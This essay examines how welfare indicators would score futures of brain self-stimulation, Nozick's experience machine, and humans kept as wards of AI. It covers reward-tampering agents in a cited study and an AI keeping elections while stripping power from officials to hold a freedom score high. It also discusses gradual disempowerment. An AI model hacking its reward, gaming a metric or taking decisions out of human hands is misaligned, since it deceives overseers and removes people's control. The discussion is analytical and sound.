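James Olds, an American psychologist, went to McGill University in Montreal in 1953 and set out to study a part of the midbrain involved in sleep. One of his electrodes missed its target. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, reprints Olds's account of what followed. Whenever the rat entered one corner of its box, Olds gave its brain a mild shock, and the rat kept going back there. He could lead it almost anywhere by rewarding each step in the right direction. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped track with mash at the end of both arms, giving it current halfway down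 the right arm. The rat always stopped there and never went on to the food. X-rays suggested that the electrode was in or near the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, but nobody definitively verified its location, according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*.

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported tests of 15 rats that could stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, pressing the lever delivered current for the first three hours and nothing for the next 30 minutes. Rats with septal electrodes spent 75 to 92 per cent of the first period pressing, but no more than about a fifth of the second. These percentages overstate the time spent pressing, because a 30-second interval counted in full if the rat pressed even once. With electrodes elsewhere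 in the brain, some rats ignored the lever and others avoided it.

In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), rats that got no current soon pressed the pedal about five times an hour or less. Rats with electrodes towards the back of the hypothalamus often pressed it about 5,000 times an hour, and those with electrodes at one site in the midbrain pressed it up to 7,000 times an hour, or nearly twice a second. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate.

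Olds also measured how much pain rats would endure for the current by making them cross a grid that gave their feet increasingly strong shocks. Well-fed rats endured far more pain to reach the current than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours endured to reach food. An economist who infers value from choices would have to conclude that the well-fed rats valued the current more than the hungry rats valued food.

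At some sites, however, the rats became satiated. A rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times an hour when given one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when given the whole day. Olds found no such satiation in the hypothalamus, so a planner who wanted people to stimulate themselves endlessly would put the electrodes there. His counts show that the current made rats repeat whatever action had produced it, but not that the rats enjoyed it.

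### The human patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in patients' brains in 1950. Many of the patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals. He hoped to treat schizophrenia by stimulating regions linked to emotion. Patients reported pleasure, but their illness did not improve much, and *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* notes that the early operations had high rates of complications such as infections and seizures. Heath's standards of consent were also poor. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) describes an experiment that his group published in 1963 on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. The report does not state that the man agreed to the experiment or understood its purpose.

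Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, also from 1963, describes two patients who could stimulate themselves. One had narcolepsy and carried a stimulator that counted his presses for 17 weeks. He preferred a button that stimulated the septal region, which made him feel good, as if he were building up to an orgasm. José Delgado recounts in *Physical Control of the Mind* that the patient could never reach one. The other patient, who had epilepsy, most often stimulated a site in the thalamus that made him feel he was about to recover a memory, and he was irritated that the memory never came. Heath concluded that patients will stimulate a region frequently for reasons other than pleasure.

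His best-known patient, B-19, was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and depression who agreed to take part while in police custody for possessing marijuana. Heath wanted to make him heterosexual, an aim that psychiatry has since abandoned. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality* cites Heath's report that B-19 stimulated his septal region up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session, or about once every seven seconds. B-19 reported pleasure, alertness and warmth, and protested each time Heath's team took the device away. Elliot Valenstein, a neuropsychologist, accused Heath of working without proper controls and of reading what he wanted into the data.

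*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode implanted in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain and discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. At the worst stage she used it all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. According to the clinical details quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current even though strong stimulation had disturbed her heart rhythm. At times she begged for someone to limit her access, then soon demanded the stimulator back. In the last two years covered by the report, she had frequent anxiety attacks and did almost nothing. The case shows that addiction to an implant is possible, but it involves a single patient with a history of severe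 pain, so it doesn't show how common such addiction would be.

Deep brain stimulation, as doctors now call the technique, is an established treatment for movement disorders and an experimental one for several psychiatric illnesses. *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, a 2012 paper by Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, describes a 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and severe anxiety who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. Synofzik tried stimulator settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked the man to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10. At 1 volt, his happiness was 2 and his anxiety 8. At 4 volts, his happiness reached 10 and his anxiety vanished. At 5 volts, he found the feeling fantastic but slightly too much, and his anxiety rose to 7. They agreed on 3 volts, which left him feeling roughly normal. The next day he asked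 to be made a little happier before he went home, and Synofzik refused.

Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* discusses whether doctors or the person with the implant should set the level of stimulation. Synofzik and his co-authors found no convincing objection in principle to using stimulation to make people happier than normal. They objected to the risk of serious harm, the cost and the lack of evidence that it would benefit people. In the imagined future, the implants are safe and cheap, so only the objection about benefit remains.

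The man's ratings come from one session, and other patients' good moods have rarely lasted. In *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, seven of 18 patients had highs that wore off about two days after a change of settings. Most of the seven wished the highs had lasted longer, and two found them a bit too much. Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2021), in *Nothing to Lose, Absolutely Everything to Gain*, followed six people with severe depression. Their moods improved only temporarily, and one patient found a setting frightening because it made them unable to stop talking. So far, implants have given some people hours or days of strong pleasure, but it is unknown whether any current could sustain it for a lifetime.

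### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, found that what he calls wanting and liking can occur separately. Liking is the pleasure itself, and wanting is the motivation to pursue something. Researchers had long assumed that an animal that works hard for something must enjoy it.

Berridge measures liking separately from wanting by watching faces. Rats and human babies lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. He and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the reward circuits of some rats. The rats no longer sought food and would have starved without a feeding tube, but they licked their lips as much as before when given sugar. In another experiment, Berridge and Heath's critic Valenstein made rats eat greedily by running a current through the hypothalamus. These rats licked their lips no more than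 usual when they tasted sugar, and if anything they gaped more, so the current had increased wanting but not liking. Berridge's group did increase liking by injecting an opioid drug into one spot in the nucleus accumbens, about a cubic millimetre in size.

A rat's facial expressions are only indirect evidence of what it feels, and taste is only one kind of pleasure. Still, the distinction between wanting and liking helps explain the human cases. Heath's patient with epilepsy kept pressing for a memory that never came, which looks like wanting with little liking. Portenoy's patient felt pleasure at first and anxiety later, but her compulsion continued. Berridge suspects that B-19's electrode also produced more wanting than liking, though Heath recorded that B-19 reported pleasure. The man in Synofzik's clinic is a better example of liking, since he rated his happiness directly and had no button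 to press. Some of the OCD patients in *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* are also better examples. They described a sudden pleasant feeling when the current came on, which one compared to being very much in love.

Mass wireheading could therefore lead to either of two futures. If the current produces liking, everyone feels wonderful, affect balance reaches its maximum, and the future is good by hedonist standards. If it produces only wanting, people press all day without enjoying it, and the future is bad by those standards because the pressing crowds out every real pleasure. An indicator based on choices would still rate this second future highly, since people are getting what they pursue hardest.

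Welfare indicators fail in different ways in the two futures. If the stimulation produces liking, the survey answers are accurate, and anything wrong must lie in what the survey leaves out. The reading itself is wrong when the stimulation produces only wanting. A choice is normally evidence that the person expects to gain something, but the current produces the choice without the gain. Someone who saw only the number of presses could not tell the two futures apart.

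### A desire that renews itself

Wanting without liking resembles the joyless daily addiction that Parfit imagined in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If every satisfied desire counts toward welfare, taking his imagined drug daily for forty years adds about 14,600 to the total. A wirehead who presses a lever 5,000 times an hour for 16 hours a day satisfies about 29 million desires a year. The current may also create each new desire as it satisfies the last. When Olds turned off the power, his first lever-pressing rat tried about seven more times and went to sleep, but a single shock it had not pressed for started it pressing again. *Dopamine and Beyond* calls this the priming effect. If people responded in the same way, a machine could raise the total as fast as they could press.

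If only global desires about one's life as a whole count, as Parfit proposed, the presses add nothing, and anyone who would rather not spend a lifetime on them is worse off for doing so. This view fits the case of the woman who begged to have her stimulator restricted, as long as we treat that request as her view of how her life should go and her later demands as cravings. We have some reason to do so, since she knew what the current felt like when she asked for the limits. But she also knew this when she asked for the stimulator back, and she was just as insistent then.

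The remedy fails for the children. A person who has had an electrode since infancy may never have formed any view of her life as a whole. If only global desires count, her life is then neither good nor bad, which is a strange conclusion about someone who has spent eighty years pressing a button she doesn't enjoy.

### The scorecard

| Indicator | If the current produces liking | If it produces only wanting |
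|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | depends on the price of the machines' care | the same |
| HDI | 0.79 at first, falling towards 0 | the same |
| Life satisfaction | close to 10, if people can answer | unclear, probably low |
| Affect balance | plus 100 points | around zero, or negative if people are anxious |
| Preference satisfaction | close to 1 | close to 1 if inferred from choices |
| Freedom index | close to 0 | close to 0 |

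GDP could be at almost any level, depending on the price of the care that machines provide. Full-time care in an American nursing home costs more than $100,000 a year. If machine care cost that much, GDP per person would be higher than it is in the United States today. If it cost $2,000 a year and people bought nothing else, GDP per person would be as low as in a very poor country, even though everyone would be getting the same care.

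The HDI falls because nobody goes to school. Suppose that people live to 85, that income is above the ceiling, and that today's adults had 15 years of schooling before they got their electrodes, but that no child will have any:

- education index = (0/18 + 15/15) / 2 = 0.5
- HDI = (1 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.79

This score is just short of the "very high" band. With an income of $2,000, the HDI would be 0.61. As the educated generation dies, mean years of schooling fall to zero, and so does the HDI, because a geometric mean is zero if any of its components is. The HDI therefore detects this future much more reliably than it detects the World State, where statisticians might count conditioning as schooling.

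The freedom index would also fall, because analysts look at the rights people can use in practice. Nobody would be voting or publishing, even if the law still guaranteed elections and a free press. Life satisfaction is the hardest to predict. Someone at the equivalent of 4 volts would probably name the top step of the ladder, but a person absorbed in bliss, or in pressing a lever, may not answer the interviewer. If only people with weak currents replied, the average would leave out everyone else.

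A government that tracked all six indicators would see at least two of them collapse. The danger comes from maximising affect balance or preference satisfaction alone.

A ceiling on the score may not remove the temptation to wirehead, even though a planner gains nothing by pushing affect balance past 100. Some evidence comes from research on AI agents, where wireheading means that an agent tampers with its own reward signal instead of earning the reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026), Metoyer trained simple agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had artificial needs, and relieving these earned at most 0.75 points per attempt, much less than they could get by finishing the task as well. Without a way to tamper, the agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs. With a button that reset their needs to zero, they learned it in 2. The best strategy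 was to press the button once or twice and still reach the goal, but the agents kept their needs low and acted almost at random. Subtracting 0.1 points per press restored success in all 20 runs that tried it, while subtracting 0.01 did so in only 3 of 20. These were small agents in simple grid worlds, but the results show that capping a satisfaction signal does not by itself keep an agent on its task.

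### The philosophy of swine

If the current does produce liking, and the liking never fades, hedonism implies that wireheads have excellent lives. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill reported an old complaint that views of this kind are "a doctrine worthy only of swine". The philosopher Fred Feldman gave a modern example in Porky, who spends his whole life in a pigsty having sex with pigs. Porky enjoys it greatly, never gets hurt, bored or lonely, and has no human friends and no interesting knowledge. Few people think his life is going well, however long it lasts. A wirehead's life is similar, except that the pleasure comes from the current instead of from pigs.

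Mill replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that we can find out which of two is better by asking people who know both. Electrodes undermine this test. B-19 knew both ordinary pleasures and the current, and he protested when he lost it. But if the current made him want to press the button more than he enjoyed pressing it, we cannot use his preference to judge which pleasure was better.

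Other hedonists accept that Porky is well off. Chris Heathwood suggests that we notice the lack of dignity, virtue and achievement in Porky's life and mistake it for a lack of well-being. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, finds it too hard to accept that Porky is well off and argues, for two reasons, that a hedonist can agree that Porky is badly off.

The first is that bodily pleasures are easy to notice, because they come on suddenly and in a definite part of the body, but may not be especially pleasurable. The pleasures of love or learning build up slowly, spread through all of one's experience and require attention to something else, so people may underestimate them. This may be true of sex and sunbathing, but it is less convincing for a current that acts directly on the reward system, since nothing obvious prevents it from producing a pleasure that is both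 easy to notice and extremely strong.

Bramble's other reason is more radical. A pleasure that merely repeats an earlier one, with nothing new in how it feels, adds nothing in itself to how well a life goes as a whole. The usual hedonist sum and Bramble's can be put side by side, leaving out pain:

- usual sum: W = the value of every episode of pleasure, added up
- Bramble's sum: W = the value of each different kind of pleasure, counted once

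If each pulse of current is worth 1 and always feels the same, a wirehead who gets 29 million pulses a year for 80 years scores about 2.3 billion if every pulse counts, but only 1 if identical experiences count once. Affect balance works like the first method, because a survey about yesterday's feelings doesn't measure whether people felt exactly the same the day before.

One objection to Bramble's view is that familiar pleasures seem worth having. His example is a woman who enjoys the same coffee every morning. He answers that such pleasures often contain something new, such as a different café or conversation, and that even exact repeats are useful because they relax people and keep them going until the next new pleasure. A wirehead has no new pleasures ahead, so on Bramble's view the repeated pulses lack even this secondary value.

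The principle that repeating an identical experience adds nothing is much harder to believe about pain than about pleasure. It implies that a second year of identical torture would do the victim no further harm in itself. A hedonist who applies the principle only to pleasure has to explain why pain is so different.

Someone designing the electrodes could also try to satisfy Bramble by varying the current. Heathwood raised a similar point about Porky, who could move to new farms, animals and drugs. Bramble replied that these would mostly be new ways of getting the same few pleasures. That reply also applies to a device with a dozen electrodes and a timer. Heath's patients had several buttons that produced different feelings, but such a device is unlikely to produce thousands of different pleasures.

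The objection that wireheading only repeats the same pleasure does not work against a device that could produce any pattern of activity in the brain. Bramble holds that a feeling is a pleasure because of how it feels, wherever it comes from. He also defines hedonism so that two people who have felt exactly the same pleasures and pains must be equally well off. If the device gave someone the precise pleasure of understanding algebra, then of hearing a Chopin nocturne, then of falling in love, each would be new and each would count. On this view, a wirehead given enough such pleasures would have one of the best lives anyone has ever lived.

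Bramble might answer that nobody can have these pleasures without the thoughts that go with them, since he says the pleasure of learning something depends on what one has learned. An experience of the American psychologist William James is some evidence against this. He breathed nitrous oxide in the 1880s and felt that he was grasping profound truths, but the notes he made at the time looked like nonsense when he was sober. A feeling of insight can apparently occur with almost no actual insight, though we don't know whether it could come in thousands of varieties this way. If it could not, the designers would have to supply the algebra, the music and the lover as well, or at least a convincing experience of them.

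## Satisfying lives built on false beliefs in the experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that supplies convincing experiences of learning, love and achievement. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and she thinks and feels that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. As far as she can tell, her life is much fuller than a wirehead's, but neither the novel nor the friend exists.

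### Nozick's two versions

In Nozick's 1974 version, "superduper neuropsychologists" run the machine, and businesses have compiled a library of experiences from other people's lives. The user picks two years of experiences, lives through them, then spends ten minutes or ten hours out of the tank picking the next two years. While inside, she believes everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside and look after them. Nozick asks whether she should plug in "for life", which she would do in two-year instalments.

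Nozick described the machine again in *The Examined Life* (1989). In this version, friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide it, and the user enters for the rest of her life, without breaks. She forgets having entered, and an optional random device can keep her future uncertain. He had no objection to short visits, which might teach people something or give them harmless pleasure.

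The changes remove some irrelevant reasons to refuse the machine. When the philosopher Dan Weijers tested the 1974 version, 9 per cent of those who refused said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. A hedonist could refuse for that reason too, so it is not evidence against hedonism. Kindly operators also give readers less reason to fear exploitation.

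Nozick thought people would refuse the machine because they want to do things, not merely have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind. The machine also confines them to a world that other people made. To meet these objections, he imagined further machines. A transformation machine would make the user as brave or kind as she liked, and a result machine would produce in the real world any result she would have produced herself. He still found something missing, and suggested that people want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality.

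Nozick's 1989 book *The Examined Life* describes a similar case without a machine. An artist is proud of his work, but the critics and his friends only pretend to admire it. His partner has secret affairs and his children detest him. He never finds out, and his life feels wonderful. Few people would want such a life for their own children, and a dislike of tanks and electrodes cannot explain their reluctance.

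### A whole population inside

Suppose that everyone lives in such a machine, and that some people entered it as adults. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw has pointed out that an ordinary person who suddenly wrote as well as Proust would find it odd. To prevent this, the machine might have to alter her mind so much that she would no longer be the same person. Children who grew up inside would need no such alteration, because they would have no other life to compare with this one.

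Now compare this population with another that has exactly the same experiences outside, where the novels and friends are real. A survey answer depends on what the respondent believes and feels. If e stands for everything she experiences, including her thoughts, and f turns experience into an answer, then:

- answer inside = f(e)
- answer outside = f(e)

The two populations therefore score the same on life satisfaction and affect balance. A longer questionnaire would not distinguish them, because the woman in the tank would say that she has friends she can count on and that most of her beliefs are true. Lenina, in *Brave New World*, could at least have told an interviewer about the voices that played under her pillow while she slept.

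The breaks in the 1974 version are an exception, since users know about the tank while they are out of it. But ten hours every two years is about one hour in 1,750. If Gallup reached 100,000 users at random moments, about 57 would be on a break. If the breaks lasted ten minutes, about one would be.

Indicators based on records do better than those based on feelings, provided that the people keeping the records are outside the machine. Nozick considered a machine that gives everyone the same illusion, with each person experiencing a matching part of it. He found this less objectionable than a solitary illusion, but still objectionable. Statisticians inside a shared illusion would record its factories, schools and elections as real.

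| Indicator | Computed outside the tanks | Computed inside a shared illusion |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | depends on the price of the machines' services | as high as the designers like |
| HDI | eventually 0, unless simulated lessons count as schooling | up to 1 |
| Life satisfaction | close to 10 | close to 10 |
| Affect balance | strongly positive | strongly positive |
| Preference satisfaction | close to 1 by people's own statements, lower if someone checks the facts | close to 1 |
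| Freedom index | close to 0 | up to 100 |

A user who experiences running a car factory produces no cars, so a statistician outside the machine would add nothing to GDP for her work. Schooling is harder to judge. A simulated mathematics course could teach real mathematics, because a proof learned in the machine is still valid, but a course on the history of an invented country could not teach real history. Someone would have to decide whether either course counted towards the HDI.

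A preference satisfaction score depends on who judges whether the preferences are met. Imagine a woman in the experience machine with ten equally strong wants, four about how her days feel and six about the world, such as having loyal friends. She believes all ten are met, so she would give herself a score of 1. An outsider who checked would give her 0.4, because only the four wants about how her days feel are met.

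Inside the shared illusion, all six indicators can reach their best values, because every figure passes through the machine before it reaches a statistician. In the other futures, anyone who looked would have seen a warning sign in some official figure, such as years of schooling or the freedom index.

### From refusal to the value of reality

Nozick's argument targets mental state theories of well-being, which hold that only experiences can in themselves make a person's life better or worse. Hedonism is the best known of these theories. On these theories, a real friend may be useful as a source of pleasure, but a perfect imitation would be just as good.

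A crude version of the argument says that most people value reality, so reality is valuable. That does not follow, any more than the popularity of money proves that everyone ought to value it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers to treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which one can lay out like this:

1. Most people would refuse the machine, although their experiences would be better inside it.
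2. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
3. The best explanation of why it matters to so many people in this way is that it really is good for a person.
4. So experiences are not the only thing that is good for a person.

For decades many philosophers treated this as decisive, and Weijers lists 28 who wrote as though it refuted hedonism or mental state theories in general. But both explanations have rivals. Evolution and upbringing might have made people care about the truth for its own sake merely because true beliefs are so useful, which would undermine step 3. Surveys cannot settle that, but researchers can use them to test step 2 by changing details of the story that should not matter and seeing whether people still refuse.

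### How many people refuse

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's 1974 story to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy, and 66 of them (84 per cent) refused to plug in. About a third of the refusers gave reasons that conflicted with the terms of the story, such as that the machine might break down. Weijers thought that another 10 per cent had overactive imaginations, because they called the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own grounds for refusing, so it seems unfair to count this as a mistake.

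These misreadings are too few to explain why most students refused. They account for about 22 of the 66 refusals. Even if all 22 students would have plugged in had they accepted the terms, 44 of the 79 students, or 56 per cent, would still have refused.

The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 71 per cent of participants refused the machine in a shorter version of the story. When they offered a pill instead, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. Pills are more familiar, which may account for part of the rise. The pill also changes only how people feel, not how they perceive the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore describes it as a different thought experiment, about whether feelings should suit the situation.

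Guido Löhr (2018) compared professional philosophers with laypeople and found little difference in how well they followed the terms of the story. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople ignored or embellished the terms. One philosopher, for example, objected that a girlfriend would be sad. The philosophers were also only slightly more consistent across different versions of the machine.

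### Attachment to the life one already has

The most important rival explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) describes experiments in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. They could swap one for the other for free, but only about 10 per cent did. Entering the experience machine would mean swapping one's whole life for an unfamiliar one, so the same bias could make people refuse even if they did not care about reality.

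In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested reversing the choice by asking people already in a machine whether they would leave. Felipe De Brigard took up this idea in a study published in 2010, asking groups of about 24 undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole life had been a simulation. As The Chronicle of Higher Education reports, 54 per cent chose reality when he told them nothing about it. Only 13 per cent did when told their real life was in a maximum security prison, and 50 per cent did when told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. He told another group that life outside was not at all like the life they had known, and 59 per cent of them preferred to stay.

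The prison result proves little, because someone can value reality and still not want to spend her life in a cell. The other results are harder for Nozick to explain. If people refused the machine only because they valued reality, most of those inside should want to get out, especially if they had a fortune waiting for them. But the groups were so small that one student's answer moved the result by about four percentage points. De Brigard also never asked his own students Nozick's original question, so the comparison relies on other people's samples. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still argues that status quo bias and aversion to risk may explain the reluctance to plug in.

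Some of this attachment may not be irrational. Basil Smith, a critic of the experiments, pointed out in 2011 that De Brigard's students would lose everyone they knew by leaving. A person who stays for friends she has loved all her life, even though they may be part of the illusion, is not making the same mistake as a student who is reluctant to give up a mug.

Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested how much relationships matter. He asked 140 American adults, recruited online, to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine with no other real people in it, and 42 per cent thought accepting would be best for them. He asked another 101 people to imagine the same offer, but with all their family and friends already in machines of their own and impossible to reach again, inside or outside. The share rose to 68 per cent. These people would have met only imitations of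 their families in the machine, but reality had become much less attractive without their real families.

In the 140-person survey, people who had felt depressed for more of the previous week were more likely to favour the machine. Weijers warned that he had tested many variables without correcting for their number, so the link may be a coincidence.

The effect of family and friends matters for a whole society, because each person who enters gives others less reason to stay out. Let s be the share of people inside. Suppose that willingness to enter rises in a straight line, from 42 per cent when nobody has entered to 68 per cent when everybody has. The numbers settle where the share inside equals the share willing to be there:

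- s = 0.42 + 0.26s
- s = 0.42 / 0.74, or about 0.57

More than half the population would end up in the machines, though most would have stayed out if nobody else had gone in. This projection assumes a linear trend, and people don't always do what they say in surveys is best for them. But status quo bias would then favour staying in the machines, since children who grew up inside would be attached to the only life they knew.

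### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers wrote a version of the story meant to keep status quo bias from favouring either side. In it, a stranger named Boris discovers that he has unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences. Boris must choose one or the other for good, and will forget having chosen. Of roughly 80 students, 55 per cent thought the machine would be better for him.

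Across the intermediate versions, removing distractions from Nozick's story raised support for the machine by 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and giving the stranger a divided past added another 12. Status quo bias may have contributed to more than one of these steps, but it probably doesn't explain the whole shift. With so few students, 55 per cent is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Weijers concluded only that his story gives no strong evidence for or against mental state theories.

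There is a further difficulty, which Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, raised against both De Brigard and Weijers. Boris's life in the machine is far more enjoyable than his real one. Someone could believe that reality is good for him and still think that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. Let c be the amount of pleasure that contact with reality is worth. The real life is then better for Boris whenever:

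c > pleasure in the machine − pleasure in reality

Hedonism implies that contact with reality adds nothing to the value of a life beyond its effect on pleasure. A test of this must make the real life and the life in the machine equally pleasant, so that any further value in contact with reality would favour the real one. Rowland presented such a choice to 81 people recruited online, and 73 of them chose reality for Boris, the person in the scenario. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

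The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Rowland's survey badly flawed because it did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. This criticism seems too harsh. Rowland asked all 73 people to explain their choice. Only one said that it made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself.

A better objection is that Boris gives up no pleasure by choosing reality. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure hedonism is true, but thinks reality would be worth 10 units of pleasure if hedonism were false. Reality then has an expected value of 0.5 units, which is enough to decide between two equally pleasant lives. The survey therefore shows that most people give reality some weight, but not that they give it much or are confident that it matters.

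The two studies of Boris together suggest that most people treat contact with reality as one good among several. Almost everyone chooses it when they lose no pleasure by it, and about half do when they would lose a great deal. Even if a clear majority chose a machine like Boris's, that would not show that most people are hedonists. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, likewise denies that majorities in favor of modified machines show that most people are open to hedonism.

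More recent evidence points the same way and does not depend on anyone's attachment to their own life. In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino had participants choose for other people whose beliefs differed from reality. Forty-two per cent treated the other person's welfare as independent of beliefs, 29 per cent cared about both beliefs and reality, and 22 per cent cared only about beliefs. About seven in ten therefore gave some weight to the facts.

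People do refuse to enter the experience machine, as Nozick predicted, partly because they care about living in reality. But his thought experiment makes that concern look stronger than it is, because entering the machine also means giving up the life and the company they already have.

### Why desire theories do not fully escape

Desire theories seem to avoid the objection. On the standard version, someone who wants to write a great novel gets what she wants only if she writes one, so the machine leaves her desire unsatisfied even though she never finds out. Most people want real friends and real achievements, so the theory implies that the machine is bad for them. A version that requires only that people believe they have succeeded is a mental state theory and has the same problem as hedonism.

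Some people do want to plug in, including 16 per cent of respondents in Weijers's survey about Nozick's 1974 story. If such a person cares only about how her life feels, the machine gives her everything she wants, and a desire theory implies that she is better off inside. Anyone who thinks the machine would still be bad for her must reject both that theory and hedonism. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also questions the common view that the machine refutes hedonism but not desire theories.

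The usual refinements of desire theories still count a person's wish to spend the rest of her life in the experience machine. The wish is a global desire in Parfit's sense, so his theory counts it. A theory that counts only informed desires also includes it, since she knows how the machine works when she agrees to enter.

A desire theorist can accept that the machine is good for the few who want it. This is easier to believe than that the World State is good for its citizens, whose desires were created by technicians. The claim about the machine becomes harder to believe if a government raises children to care only about how their lives feel and then puts them all in tanks. Their preference satisfaction would be close to 1 even if an outsider checked whether each desire was actually fulfilled, because all their desires would be about their own minds.

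Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be informed made little difference in *Brave New World*, but it has more effect here. It discounts the satisfaction of anyone who would stop being satisfied on learning about the tank. De Brigard's question comes close to testing this, and about half his students said they would stay. If their answers are a fair guide, Sumner's theory would count the high ratings of about half the people in the tanks and discount the rest, although everyone in the tanks lives the same way.

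In 1989 Nozick wrote that connection to actuality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that people desire it because it is important. On his view, the people who want to plug in are mistaken about their own good, and the children raised to want nothing else have lost something too. This is an objective list theory, and it implies that the machine is bad for everyone. Like Nussbaum's list of capabilities, it means overruling people about their own lives, in this case contented, well-informed adults who would never notice anything missing.

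## Humans kept comfortable as wards of AI

People in the experience machine live pleasantly but are wrong about almost everything around them. In this future, people also live well, but nobody is drugged, wired up or mistaken about their world. They are healthy and rich, with real friends and children. They know how their society works and are pleased with it. AI systems make every major decision about society, such as what the economy produces, what the laws say and how to respond to threats. People still decide where to live, whom to marry and what to eat, but they could not take back the larger decisions even if everyone wanted to.

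These people are wards because a guardian they cannot dismiss meets their needs and makes their important decisions. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) compares the arrangement to a conservatorship, which places an adult who cannot manage her own affairs under someone else's care. Krook imagines well-meaning AI placing all of humanity under a conservatorship for its own good. Once machines decide better than people do, anyone who insists on choosing for herself gets worse results, so submitting looks sensible.

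### The scorecard

| Indicator | Likely score | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | very high | machines produce far more than people ever did |
| HDI | close to 1 | long lives, long schooling, income above the ceiling |
| Life satisfaction | high | people's lives are going well and they know it |
| Affect balance | strongly positive | comfort, company and free time |
| Preference satisfaction | close to 1 | people get nearly everything they want, except power |
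| Freedom index | 88 to 100 if elections and rights continue | analysts see free elections, courts and newspapers |

In this scenario, people tell interviewers that they are doing well, and their answers are accurate. If the scores are misleading, it is because only the freedom index covers who makes the decisions.

If families saw no point in educating children for work that machines do better, the HDI could fall but remain in the "very high" band. For example, if expected and mean schooling both dropped to nine years, the education index would be (9/18 + 9/15) / 2 = 0.55. With the health and income indices at 1, the HDI would be (1 × 0.55 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.82.

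People who want a say in how the world is run would have slightly lower preference satisfaction, unless they stopped wanting one, as people with adaptive preferences do.

The freedom index seems the most likely indicator to detect the problem. Freedom House's analysts ask whether elected leaders determine the government's policies, whether outside forces dominate people's political choices, and whether the government operates openly. But each of these questions is worth only 4 points out of 100. A country that scored zero on all three and full marks on the other 22 would total 88, and Freedom House would still class it as free. The analysts might not deduct even those 12 points, because elected ministers would still sign every law and ministers have always taken advice. If every party takes the same advice from the same AI systems, the result of a fair election makes no difference to policy.

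Guardians who openly abolished elections would lose the 12 points that the index gives for free and fair elections, and more on related questions, such as whether the opposition has a realistic chance of winning power at the polls. An AI system with orders to keep the freedom index high would therefore have a reason to keep holding elections but take decisions out of the hands of elected officials.

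### How people could become wards without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose power even if no AI system tried to seize it. In its account, economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to keep them running, which the paper suggests may matter more. A state that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep them fairly content, whatever its constitution says, and even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders.

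AI that does the same work better and more cheaply removes this dependence. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. If that share fell towards zero, people might still live well on investments or state payments, but they could no longer threaten to stop working. Companies that insisted on human decision-makers would lose business to those that did not, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals, so the overall result could come about even if nobody wanted it.

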